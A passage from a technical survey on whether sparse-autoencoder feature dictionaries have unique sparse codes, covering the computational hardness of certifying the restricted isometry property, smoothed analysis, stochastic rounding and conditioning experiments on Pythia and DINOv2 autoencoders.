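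Ding and colleagues prove that polynomials of degree much below s²/M fail at this task as the matrices grow. Evaluating a polynomial of degree D in the entries takes very roughly N^D steps. According to the *low-degree conjecture*, no algorithm with a similar running time does better than these polynomials on natural problems of this kind. If the conjecture is true, certification takes about N^(s²/M) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is more than any fixed power of N once s is well above √M.

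### The lazy algorithm

Koiran and Zouzias had already found an algorithm with a matching running time. Their *lazy algorithm* checks every set of r atoms, where r is smaller than s, and extends the result to larger sets. If a dictionary with unit-length atoms has the RIP at sparsity r with constant ε, then it also has the RIP at sparsity s with constant

ε(s − 1)/(r − 1)

The proof is an averaging argument. The error for a set of s atoms is a sum of contributions from pairs of atoms. Every pair belongs to the same number of subsets of size r, so if the error on each subset is small, the error on the whole set can't be too large. With r = 2, this gives the coherence bound. A larger r gives a better bound but requires checking many more sets. For large random matrices, an r of about s²/M is enough, again up to logarithmic factors.

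In the running example, √M is about 28, so s = 80 is well above it. The ratio s²/M is 6,400/768, or about 8.3, and 4,096 to the power 8.3 is about 10³⁰. This is far fewer operations than brute force needs, but a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would still take about 30,000 years.

This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter a lot at this size. With r = 9, the lazy algorithm could certify s = 80 only if every set of nine atoms preserved squared lengths to within about 10%. In a random dictionary of this shape, the most similar pair of atoms alone distorts squared lengths by about 19%, so the algorithm would run for 30,000 years and return no certificate.

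The lower bound isn't much more informative for the running example. Researchers treat polynomials of degree up to a multiple of log N as a stand-in for fast algorithms. The natural logarithm of 4,096 is 8.3, the same as s²/M, so the example lies near the boundary between easy and hard. A Gaussian dictionary of this size also lacks the full RIP at s = 80, so the theorem's result about certifiers doesn't apply to it.

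A smaller run of the lazy algorithm is feasible and helps a little. The exhaustive check of four-atom sets described earlier proves uniqueness only for k = 2 if it records just whether each set is independent. Measuring how far each set is from dependence and then applying the formula above would, by a rough estimate, certify k = 4 or perhaps 5 for a Gaussian dictionary, compared with k = 3 using coherence.

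### How strong is the evidence for hardness?

The low-degree conjecture has a good record. In *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a survey of the method, Wein (2025) explains that low-degree polynomials tend to capture the best known tools for problems such as planted clique and community detection. Many of those tools depend on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and polynomials of fairly low degree can imitate them. A fast algorithm that beat the prediction would probably need a new idea. Wein also warns against overconfidence, since the proofs cover only the polynomials themselves.

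That warning looks justified, because a 2025 counterexample disproved Hopkins's formal version of the conjecture, even for problems with added noise. The counterexample is a symmetric planted problem that polynomials of nearly linear degree can't solve, but an algorithm based on decoding error-correcting codes solves it in far less time than the conjecture predicts. This has limited direct effect on the dictionary result, because Ding and colleagues had already noted that Hopkins's version didn't quite cover their distributions. Their result relies on a looser claim about "natural" problems, and one could dismiss a planted code as unnatural.

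*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example that is harder to dismiss. Robust subspace recovery means finding a subspace that contains an unusually large share of the data points when the remaining points may be misleading. The paper gives a simple polynomial-time algorithm for a version of this problem that low-degree polynomials fail to solve. The algorithm exploits anti-concentration, the tendency of random quantities not to pile up around a single value.

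This problem somewhat resembles certifying a dictionary, since a witness also means that vectors lie in a smaller space than they should. But the same trick may not work. In the planted dictionary, 768 rows are nearly perpendicular to the hidden vector x. Any 768 rows in a 4,096-dimensional space are *exactly* perpendicular to a 3,328-dimensional space of vectors, so x is unusual for having so few nonzero entries, not for being nearly perpendicular to the rows.

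In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) prove that when low-degree polynomials fail on a symmetric planted problem, some concrete methods also fail once a little noise is present. For square matrices with Gaussian entries, these methods are statistics that count small patterns of a fixed size. The result justifies part of the heuristic, but the methods it rules out are fairly simple, and a certifier could use a more elaborate one.

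As of September 2026, the recent wave of AI results had not overturned the planted clique conjecture, the other source of evidence. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that there is still no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n. Their algorithms improve the constant multiplying √n. One finds cliques of about 0.33√n vertices in roughly the time it takes to multiply two matrices, whereas the best earlier method of nearly linear speed needed about 0.61√n. In a graph with a million vertices, this lowers the required clique size from about 610 to 330. The improvement doesn't affect the asymptotic conjecture, but it matters to a practitioner working with one graph of a fixed size.

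The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a reason for caution about any hardness conjecture, although none of the results here depend on that hypothesis. It also shows that an asymptotic result may mean little at practical sizes. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Similarly, a certifier could refute the low-degree prediction without helping anyone check 4,096 atoms.

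Together, these results are decent evidence that no fast certifier works for large Gaussian dictionaries when s is well above √M. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP, and it has little bearing on a single dictionary of ordinary size.

### Structured matrices that come with a proof

Random matrices may be hard to certify, but some structured matrices have been proved to have the RIP. For decades, mathematicians have looked for explicit matrices (ones a computer can construct without random choices) that have the RIP at high sparsity. Elementary constructions reach a sparsity s of about √M. Before late 2026, the best unconditional result raised the exponent of M above 1/2 by less than one ten-millionth.

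*Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, November 2026) raised the exponent to 2/3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the main theorem in a single attempt, and Kümmerle and Mixon then worked out why the proof succeeds. Earlier constructions kept all the cosines between atoms as small as possible. The new one allows a few larger cosines but arranges them so that no small group of atoms contains many of them. The proof bounds the effect of the small cosines as usual by adding them up, and bounds the effect of the large ones by counting the edges of a graph that joins strongly overlapping atoms.

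The theorem doesn't contradict the evidence that certification is hard, because Kümmerle and Mixon design the matrix and its proof together. Someone certifying an arbitrary matrix would first have to find a helpful structure in it. The construction also doesn't help at the size of an SAE, because its formula for s gives 0 at around 768 dimensions and reaches 80 only at about 200 billion.

One lesson from the paper for ordinary dictionaries is that low coherence doesn't reliably mean high spark. Kümmerle and Mixon note that matrices with the smallest possible coherence often contain dependent sets of only about √M atoms. A training method that only pushed atoms apart could therefore produce an excellent coherence score and still leave a small dependent set.

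The other is a limit on proofs that use only the absolute values of the cosines, ignoring whether they cancel. For large matrices, such proofs can't reach an s above about M^(2/3). The underlying inequality also applies at finite sizes. For any dictionary with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, a proof of this kind can't establish a δ below about 0.80 at s = 80, and for δ = 0.5 it can't certify any k above 20. Coherence could certify only k = 8 at best, so there may be room for improvement, though nobody has a fast test that reaches this limit on arbitrary dictionaries.

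### Do learned dictionaries look random?

A dictionary starts from random weights, but training moves its atoms towards directions useful for reconstruction. Findings from earlier sections suggest that the trained dictionary is far from Gaussian. Trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which would be extremely unlikely in a random dictionary of this size. In the Pythia autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues, the average squared cosine within the sets of 80 atoms that the encoder tends to select is about 0.0023, compared with 0.0013 for random atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms are concentrated in a region with relatively few dimensions, while random atoms are spread evenly over all directions.

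So we can't assume that a trained dictionary has full spark, as a random one does, or that it is as hard to certify. The proof by Ding and colleagues depends on Gaussian entries. Wang and colleagues allow other distributions, but their reduction still produces independent entries, whereas the entries of a trained atom depend on one another and on the other atoms.

Structure often makes defects easier to find. Comparing every pair of atoms reveals near-duplicates and near-opposites in seconds, and crowded regions can help locate larger witnesses. If 60 atoms lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, any 51 of them would be dependent, and routine linear algebra would produce a witness once someone identified that group. A search through random sets of 80 atoms would almost certainly miss it, but clustering atoms by similarity might find it.

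The same structure tends to make certificates useless. One pair of similar atoms spoils both the lazy algorithm's result and the coherence bound, because every larger set that contains the pair has at least as much error as the pair.

A structure that makes checking easier can also limit uniqueness. Suppose the 4,096 atoms fell into 64 groups of 64, with every group perpendicular to the others. A smallest dependent set would then lie within one group, leaving far fewer sets to check. But the groups share 768 dimensions, so at least one group spans 12 or fewer. Any 13 atoms in that group are dependent, so codes stop being unique by k = 7.

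For a real dictionary, it therefore makes sense to look for structure before worrying about average-case hardness. Similar pairs or crowded groups of atoms, if present, may settle the question quickly by supplying a witness, or at least a near-witness. If a dictionary passes those tests and its remaining atoms look like independent random directions, its codes are more likely to be unique, but proving this for k = 40 may be as hard as it is for a Gaussian dictionary.

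## Does a small random perturbation remove the difficulty?

A trained dictionary probably falls somewhere between the worst possible matrix and a purely random one. Smoothed analysis is a way to study such cases. Spielman and Teng introduced it in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2001) to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, is fast in practice although some inputs make it extremely slow. An algorithm's smoothed complexity is its expected running time after a little random noise is added to the input, for whichever original input makes that expected time longest. For the simplex algorithm, it grows only polynomially as the input gets larger or the noise gets smaller.

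Smoothed analysis is worst-case analysis when there is almost no noise and average-case analysis when there is a lot. A later survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, compares it to blurring a plot of the running time over all inputs, which shrinks isolated spikes but leaves broad peaks.

For dictionaries, exact dependence is an isolated spike and near-dependence is a broad peak.

### Exact dependence disappears

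Adding independent Gaussian noise with variance ρ²/768 to every entry of any dictionary with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms of length 1 moves each atom by a distance of about ρ. The new dictionary has a spark of 769 with probability 1, whatever the original's spark was.

As with a purely random dictionary, a dependence among 768 or fewer atoms would require some set of 768 atoms to have determinant zero. The noise values for which that happens have no volume, just as a curve has no area. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011) note the same fact in *Full Spark Frames* for matrices with independent continuous entries. The argument also applies to perturbed versions of the dictionaries that encode clique problems. A program that ignores its input and prints "769" therefore gives the correct spark for any perturbed dictionary with probability 1.

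The result barely changes for noise on a computer, which can take only finitely many values. Suppose the noise in each entry takes one of ten equally likely values. For an atom to lie in the span of 79 others, at least 689 of its coordinates must each hit one particular value, which has probability at most 10⁻⁶⁸⁹. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose the atom and the 79 others, so the chance that some 80 atoms are linearly dependent is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

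A laboratory could therefore add noise with ρ = 0.0001 to its dictionary, leave the reconstructions practically unchanged, and be almost certain that no activation has two exact codes. But this would not make it easier to tell which features were active.

### Near-duplicates remain

Suppose two atoms differ by a vector of length 0.01. They are linearly independent unless they are parallel. If a code uses the first atom with coefficient c, replacing it with the second changes the reconstruction by a vector 0.01|c| in length.

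For c = 1, the change is 0.01, while the typical SAE error on Pythia activations is 0.4. If the change is at right angles to the existing error, as it roughly tends to be in 768 dimensions, the error rises from 0.4 to about 0.4001. This difference is too small to use for choosing between the two codes, and it shrinks with smaller coefficients.

If the two atoms were identical before we added the noise, they end up about 1.4ρ apart. The typical error can hide a gap of up to 0.8, so the noise would have to separate the atoms by more than that to expose a swap with c = 1. This requires ρ to be above about 0.57. Noise that large would move every atom by more than half its own length, which would ruin the dictionary.

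Aigner-Horev, Hefetz and Trushkin (2025) make this point more generally in *Smoothed Analysis in Compressed Sensing*. They call it futile to look for the RIP in a matrix plus small noise, because the original matrix's effect on each sparse vector remains, so the sum nearly preserves lengths only if the original already did. Multiplying a matrix by a random one can produce the RIP, but each new atom is then a random mixture of the old ones, so any labels would be lost.

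### How far apart does noise push larger sets?

The *smallest singular value* of a set of atoms is the shortest length a combination of them can have when its coefficient vector has length 1. It is zero when the atoms are linearly dependent. If it is at least 1/τ for every set of 80 atoms, two 40-atom codes that both reproduce an activation to within ε can differ by at most 2ετ.

*Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) defines a robust version of the Kruskal rank. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest r for which every set of r columns is linearly independent. If the matrix's columns are linearly dependent, this is one less than the spark. The *robust Kruskal rank* is the largest r for which the smallest singular value of every set of r columns is at least 1/τ.

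In the running example, any 79 atoms span at most 79 dimensions, which leaves at least 689 in which the noise can push another atom away from that span. Whatever the original dictionary was, the atom's distance from the span is very unlikely to be much smaller than ρ. A standard bound on Gaussian lengths, applied to all 5 × 10¹⁷¹ choices of one atom and 79 others, shows that every set of 80 atoms has a smallest singular value of at least 0.03ρ, except with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰.

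This theorem establishes robust uniqueness without assuming anything about the starting dictionary, but its guarantee weakens as the perturbation gets smaller. For ρ = 0.01, it allows two codes to differ by about 6,700ε. A better proof could improve the factor of 0.03, but no proof that covers every starting dictionary can guarantee a smallest singular value much larger than ρ, because two features that were duplicates before the perturbation have a smallest singular value of about ρ. At ρ = 0.01, even a bound of ρ would allow the codes to differ by 200ε.

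The problem is much worse for larger sets. *The smoothed complexity of Frank-Wolfe methods via conditioning of random matrices* (Rademacher and Shu, 2020) proves that a large Gaussian matrix with a fixed proportion more columns than rows almost always contains a set of as many atoms as dimensions, here 768, whose smallest singular value is exponentially small in the dimension. The atoms in that set are independent, but a tiny error would hide this. A spark of 769 therefore poorly describes how many active atoms a dictionary can support in practice.

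### What the published theorems guarantee

Much of the work on smoothed singular values comes from tensor decomposition. A tensor is an array of numbers with three or more indices, such as the averages of all products of three coordinates in a dataset. Averages of products of two coordinates usually determine a model's hidden components only up to a rotation, but averages of products of three or more often determine them completely. This makes tensors more relevant to dictionary uniqueness than to code uniqueness.

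Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues use the same noise as above, with a typical length of ρ per vector. They multiply every coordinate of one perturbed vector by every coordinate of another, which turns a pair of 768-dimensional vectors into one vector with 589,824 entries. With high probability, up to 294,912 of these product vectors are robustly linearly independent, and the smallest singular value of the matrix they form is at least (ρ/768)⁹, or about 10⁻⁴⁴ for ρ = 0.01.

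*Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues, 2018) improved this bound considerably and allowed a vector to be multiplied by itself. For 4,096 atoms and the same noise, its bound is about 3 × 10⁻¹², ignoring an unspecified constant. Both bounds shrink only polynomially with the dimension, as the theory requires, but neither would be much use with an SAE's error.

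These theorems also avoid the main difficulty of code uniqueness, which is that it depends on every set of 80 atoms. After the multiplication there are more dimensions than vectors, so it is enough to show that the full set of vectors is linearly independent. A computer can find the smallest singular value of that one set directly.

Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis*, extended the method to matrices whose columns share the same noise, which earlier proofs mostly couldn't handle. Their main theorem again gives a polynomial bound, but it requires the number of perturbed vectors to be a small fraction of the dimension, while a feature dictionary has several times *more* atoms than dimensions. (A corrected version of the paper keeps this theorem but withdraws an application to decomposing polynomials.)

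The theorem of Aigner-Horev and colleagues covers matrices with more columns than rows. The condition behind the linear-programming test is that no nonzero vector v with Dv = 0 has half or more of its total absolute value in its k largest entries. A noise-tolerant form of this condition applies to every v and adds a term proportional to the length of Dv to the bound. The theorem shows that an arbitrary matrix plus random noise satisfies this form with high probability. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k log N, which is the best possible rate, and the noise can have fairly heavy tails.

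However, the rate assumes that the noise in each entry stays comparable to the largest entry of the original matrix. For Gaussian noise and atoms whose entries all have the same size, their formula requires at least a constant times

k log N × (1 + 1/ρ)²

dimensions. If we optimistically set the constant to 1, noise a tenth as long as the atoms would require about 40,000 dimensions for k = 40 and N = 4,096. With 768 dimensions, the noise would have to be almost twice as long as the atoms. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so smaller noise might also work, but duplicates again limit what anyone could prove. If the original dictionary contains a duplicate pair, the factor on the extra term has to be at least about 1/ρ.

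### Do training and rounding supply the noise?

A trained dictionary is arguably already smoothed, because training starts from random weights and uses a random batch of activations at each step. This randomness makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that exact dependences are rare in trained dictionaries.

The smoothed theorems need more than that, because they assume that independent noise is added after the adversary has chosen the matrix and that nothing then removes it. Training keeps adjusting the atoms after each random disturbance and tends to undo changes that make reconstruction worse. Its noise is also far from independent. In plain gradient descent, a single input moves every active atom in the direction of the reconstruction error, so atoms that are active together move along the same line. Trained SAEs contain near-opposite pairs of atoms, and the crowded region in the GPT-2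 experiments reappeared with every seed. Both findings suggest that training noise does not spread atoms out the way Gaussian noise would.

Numerical rounding, at least in its usual form, is an even weaker candidate. Rounding to the nearest stored value is deterministic, so two identical atoms remain identical.

Stochastic rounding instead rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average is correct. *Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices* (2024) proves that this makes extremely tall matrices full rank with high probability, even if their columns were dependent before rounding. But with a million rows, the theorem allows at most 16 columns. Ma, Yu and Drineas (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values*, remove most of this restriction, so the number of columns can be a fixed fraction of the number of rows.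 They also show that stochastic rounding tends to raise whole clusters of small singular values, not just the smallest.

A set of 80 atoms in 768 dimensions has roughly the right shape for this result. If we store the weights in 8 bits, with 256 levels between −0.2 and 0.2, the levels are about 0.0016 apart. The main term of the bound for one typical set is then about 0.018, before some corrections that reduce it. Two identical atoms would end up about 0.025 apart, which is tiny compared with an error of 0.4. With 16 bits, both numbers would be about 256 times smaller.

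The theorem also applies to only one matrix at a time. To cover every set of 80 atoms by adding up the failure probabilities, we would need each probability to be below about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, and the bound weakens as we require a smaller failure probability.

### Does smoothing make certification easy?

The bound of 0.03ρ holds with overwhelming probability over the random noise, and it can be derived without inspecting the dictionary. Whoever adds the noise can therefore rely on the bound, but it does not certify a file of finished weights. The guarantee for a random dictionary has the same limitation.

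Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues explain that the failure probability in a smoothed theorem is essentially the fraction of bad points around any given point. Even if that fraction is 10⁻⁶⁰, training may lead to a bad point, since it doesn't choose points at random. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues call the perturbation "one-shot" because we can't ask for another instance if it produces a bad one.

Some fast certifier might still work on most perturbed dictionaries. The evidence from random dictionaries counts against this, because a Gaussian matrix is a perturbation of the zero matrix. Rademacher and Shu use this same starting point to show that some quantities remain badly behaved after smoothing.

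The zero matrix isn't a dictionary, and any noise is large compared with zero, so we can instead start from a Gaussian dictionary whose atoms have length about 1 and add independent Gaussian noise of length 0.01. The sum of two independent Gaussian matrices is Gaussian, so the result is another Gaussian dictionary with a slightly different scale. Suppose a fast certifier approved most perturbations of every starting dictionary whose perturbations usually have the RIP. It would then approve most large Gaussian dictionaries, but the work on average-case certification suggests that no fast method can do this when s is well above √M. The average-case hardness therefore remains, however small the noise is.

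It carries over only for a fixed margin, such as δ = 0.5. The near-witness planted in that work keeps about 40% of its length, so a certifier that guaranteed only a smallest singular value of at least 0.03ρ would not have to detect it. The argument does not rule out fast certificates for such small margins, but they would have little practical use.

Worst-case hardness can also survive small noise. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (Bläser and Manthey, 2012) develops a framework for asking whether a problem, rather than one algorithm for it, remains hard after smoothing, and proves that some problems do. For the RIP, a similar conclusion follows from Weed's theorem, which leaves a gap between good and bad matrices. In a 768 by 4,096 dictionary, Gaussian noise of length ρ per atom typically changes the length of Dv by at most about 3.3ρ times the length of v. If this change is small compared with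 the gap, the noise doesn't turn a good matrix into a bad one or the reverse. A fast method for perturbed matrices could then be used to solve the original problem by adding the noise first, so no such method exists unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Weed's result holds even for matrices that never stretch a vector too much, so it applies to the half of the RIP that is needed for uniqueness. But it doesn't specify how large the gap is, and the noise it tolerates may be very small.

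Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues point out that this kind of argument doesn't apply to many learning problems, because the noise in those problems affects hidden parameters and nobody can imitate it by changing the data. A verifier has the dictionary and can add noise to it directly, so this exception doesn't apply to verification.

Smoothing makes some certification problems easy. Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues give a fast algorithm that, for most small perturbations of a subspace of matrices, certifies that the perturbed subspace is a definite distance from every rank-one matrix of length 1. Physicists can use this to certify quantum entanglement. The problem resembles ours because code uniqueness also requires a subspace (the vectors that D sends to zero) to avoid a particular set (the vectors with at most 80 nonzero entries).

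The method relies on describing the special set with low-degree polynomial equations. A matrix has rank at most one exactly when all its 2-by-2 determinants are zero, so degree 2 is enough. For vectors with at most 80 nonzero entries, the simplest equations set every product of 81 different coordinates to zero, and no equation of lower degree holds for all these vectors. The algorithm would have to work in the space of degree-81 polynomials in 4,096 variables, which has about 10¹⁷² dimensions, more than the number of sets brute force would check.

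## Can tests on observed activations replace a proof over all combinations?

None of the fast methods so far can prove that codes in the 4,096-atom dictionary are unique over all 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. But a network only uses a tiny fraction of those sets, and a laboratory may only care whether the activations its model actually produces have unique codes. This is a weaker claim, and parts of it take little compute to check.

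### Uniqueness for almost every activation

The results on coherence showed that two supports can share a few activations even when almost no activation built from one can be built from the other. For example, if two supports each have 40 independent atoms and there is only one linear dependence among all 80, the shared activations all lie on a single line.

Tropp uses this to get well past the square-root limit on coherence. The theorem requires the atoms to be spread evenly over all directions, with a coherence of at most c/log N and at most cM/log N active atoms, where c is an unspecified constant. If we then pick a support uniformly at random, almost every activation built from it has a unique sparsest code, and the probability of picking a support for which this fails is of order 1/N. In the running example, M/log N is about 92, while coherence alone could certify at most 15 active atoms.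 But we can't apply the theorem at k = 40 without knowing c, because a Gaussian dictionary with a coherence of 0.19 meets the conditions only if c is at least 1.6.

The reasoning behind the theorem also gives a direct test that doesn't involve c. If the 40 atoms of a support S are independent, almost every activation built from them has a unique 40-atom code exactly when none of the other 4,056 atoms lies in their span. If a typical activation built from S has a second code on another 40-atom support T, the span of T must contain the span of S. The span of S has 40 dimensions and the span of T has at most 40, so the two are equal, and every atom of T lies in the span of S. Conversely, if an outside atom lies in the span of S, it can replace one of the atoms of S without changing the span, so every activation built from S has a second code.

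In the red-square example with k = 2, the support of "red" and "square" fails this test because "red square" lies in its span. The support of "red" and the unrelated third feature passes, even though the whole dictionary violates the spark condition.

For one support of 40 atoms, the test takes roughly 125 million multiplications. Running it on the supports of all 512 million tokens that Nelson and colleagues trained on would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would finish in a fraction of a second. NP-hardness doesn't prevent this, because each check concerns one known support.

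However, the test assumes exact reconstruction. With an error of 0.4, a rival support only needs to come close to one particular activation, not span the same space as S, so there are again about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports to consider. The distance from S to the nearest outside atom is still worth recording, because a very small distance means there is a near-witness with at most 41 atoms.

### Random supports and real ones

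A statistical version of the RIP requires the inequality to hold for most sets of s atoms instead of all of them. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (Barg, Mazumdar and Wang, 2015) gives sufficient conditions for it that a computer can check quickly. The conditions combine the coherence, the average squared cosine between an atom and the others, and a measure of how evenly the atoms cover the space. For some matrices built from error-correcting codes, a number of dimensions proportional to s is enough to satisfy the statistical version.

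The constants are too large for the running example to meet the conditions. One condition requires four positive terms to sum to less than 0.092, but for s = 80 and M = 768 one of those terms alone is at least 0.21. Drawing random sets of 80 atoms and measuring them directly would be more informative.

*Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour, 2009) points out that even a dictionary with the statistical RIP may not have unique codes. Suppose only one in 10²⁰ sets of 80 atoms is dependent. Two codes picked at random will then almost certainly produce different activations. But a given code has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible rival supports, and one in 10²⁰ of those is still more than 10⁷⁶. Calderbank and colleagues therefore define a stronger property that includes uniqueness for most codes, and prove it for matrices whose columns form a group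 under entrywise multiplication. There is no reason to expect the columns of a learned dictionary to form such a group.

These results also assume that all supports are equally likely, which is unrealistic. Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, represented small patches of a standard test photograph with wavelets and found that the large, coarse wavelets appeared much more often than the small ones. Their theorems let each atom have its own frequency, but require the atoms that appear most often to overlap least with the rest.

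This setting is closer to a language model, but it still assumes that atoms activate independently, except that the number of active atoms is fixed. Real features tend to occur together. For example, an input that activates one atom for Korean text will probably activate several.

### An RIP for observed codes

Nelson and colleagues use the distribution of supports that the SAE produces. Their *approximate RIP* requires the RIP inequality to hold for every vector on the union of two independent inputs' supports, for every such union that occurs with positive probability. Each union contains at most 80 atoms. Unions are necessary because a collision between two codes involves the atoms of both.

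The condition applies even to atoms that may never be active on the same input, such as one for Korean text and one for English legal citations, because a union of two supports can contain both. Any two atoms that the SAE ever uses must therefore have an absolute cosine of at most δ. If the SAE uses two atoms with a cosine of −0.99, however rarely, then δ is at least 0.99.

The condition excludes many rival codes that the SAE has never used. Suppose some atom outside an observed support S lay in the span of S. Then the union of S with any observed support containing that atom would be linearly dependent, which the approximate RIP forbids. So if the SAE uses every atom at least occasionally, and coefficients vary continuously, almost every activation built from an observed support has only one k-sparse code. This covers rival codes on all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, but again only when reconstruction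 is exact.

The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues allows for errors and compares two separately trained SAEs. In outline, it assumes that

- both SAEs have the approximate RIP with some δ below 1,
- for every atom, some pair of observed supports has only that atom in common,
- the coefficients on each observed support vary enough to fill out a region of k-dimensional space, and
- activations are bounded, and both SAEs reconstruct every one of them to within a specified error.

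The two dictionaries and their codes must then approximately agree, up to the order and sign of the atoms. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. In the proof, which resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's argument about intersecting supports, low error forces the spaces spanned by the two SAEs' supports to nearly coincide.

The difficulty is the specified error, which can be at most

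ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

and ζ measures how varied the codes on one support are. For activations of length at most 1, the most favourable values are δ = 0 and ζ of about 1, which give a limit of about 0.0066 at k = 40. The typical error of 0.4 on Pythia activations is about 60 times larger. The ζ that the proof itself guarantees is far worse. The argument divides the codes on one support among all the supports that the second SAE might use, then raises the result to the 40th power, which leaves a value below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ for the running example.

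The theorem explains why good conditioning and low error should make SAEs more consistent, but it doesn't apply to any of the language-model SAEs in the paper. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that checking the RIP remains NP-hard and that the agreement may not extend beyond the training distribution.

Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak while formalizing the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs a varied batch of codes whose inputs also share a support in the *second* SAE, which the original assumption didn't provide. They repaired the assumption. Lean checks most of the new argument, but not the step that derives the varied batch from the repaired assumption.

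### Does better conditioning make codes agree?

To measure conditioning, Nelson and colleagues take a set S of atoms and form G, the table of inner products between them. Their statistic is

tr(G²)/|S| − 1

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and |S| is the number of atoms. For atoms of length 1, this equals the average squared distance of the eigenvalues of G from 1. It is zero when the atoms are all at right angles, and about 0.103 for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions.

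Measuring every pair of inputs would take a lot of computation, so Nelson and colleagues instead take, for a single input, the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs in absolute value, before the SAE sets any to zero. With k = 40, the first 40 are roughly the input's own support, and the next 40 tend to be the atoms most easily confused with it. They also use the statistic as a penalty during training to push easily confused atoms apart.

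They compared four designs: a standard TopK autoencoder, a signed version that allows negative coefficients, the signed version with the penalty, and a version that also has a more powerful five-step encoder. For each design, they trained several SAEs with different seeds, matched the atoms, and measured the overlap between the supports that two SAEs chose for the same input. Overlap is the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in either. They also discarded the encoders and found new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time.

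The results on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2, both at the size of the running example, were as follows.

| Model | Design | Squared error | Statistic | SAE code overlap | Solver code overlap | Atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia | Signed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Pythia | Signed, penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
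| Pythia | Signed, penalty, five-step | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | Standard TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | Signed | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | Signed, penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | Signed, penalty, five-step | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

On Pythia, the penalty lowered the statistic from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random atoms. The overlap between two solver runs rose from 0.398 to 0.472, or from about 23 shared atoms out of 40 to 26. But the overlap between the SAEs' own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526, or from about 31 shared atoms to 28. On DINOv2, both overlaps rose. Better conditioning seems to help a solver that works from the dictionary alone, but the encoder may not benefit.

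The encoder's role is clearer in synthetic data with a known dictionary. With random true atoms, the signed design had a solver overlap of 0.914, but its own codes overlapped by only 0.487. The penalty changed almost nothing because random atoms are already well conditioned. The five-step encoder raised the overlap to 0.997. On real activations, the same encoder reconstructed better but made the codes less consistent, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training.

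In a harder synthetic test, the true atoms came in clusters. The penalty reduced the statistic from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised the SAE overlap from 0.393 to 0.497. With the five-step encoder, the statistic went back up to 0.230, but the overlap reached 0.873, the best in that test. The statistic probably rose because the true atoms overlap, so a dictionary that recovers them must overlap too. Codes can therefore be consistent without a low value of the statistic. A low value doesn't guarantee consistency either, since the standard TopK design had a value of 0.098 on the random dictionary but a code overlap of only 0.113.

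### What the average can hide

Uniqueness depends on the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is zero exactly when the atoms are linearly dependent. The statistic averages over all the eigenvalues, so a single zero has little effect on it.

With 80 atoms, an eigenvalue of zero contributes (0 − 1)²/80, or 0.0125, to the statistic. The eigenvalues always sum to 80, so the other 79 must average slightly more than 1, which brings the statistic's minimum to 1/79, or about 0.0127. A set with a statistic of 0.114, well above that minimum, could therefore contain an exact witness. The standard design's value of 0.183 could come from mild overlap among all 80 atoms or from a random-looking set that contains three pairs of exact duplicates.

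A statistic below 0.0127 would prove that a particular set is independent, and one below about 0.0032 would guarantee that no vector on it loses more than half its squared length. But most sets cannot have values this low. By the Welch bound, the statistic's average over all sets of 80 atoms is at least 0.084 for any dictionary of this shape.

The published figures are also averages over inputs. If one input in a thousand had a dependent set, its zero eigenvalue would raise the overall figure by only about 0.00001. The shortcut examines one set per input, whereas the theorem requires the condition to hold on every union of two observed supports. The 80 largest encoder outputs are sensible to check, but the worst union may not be among them.

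### Measuring the smallest eigenvalue

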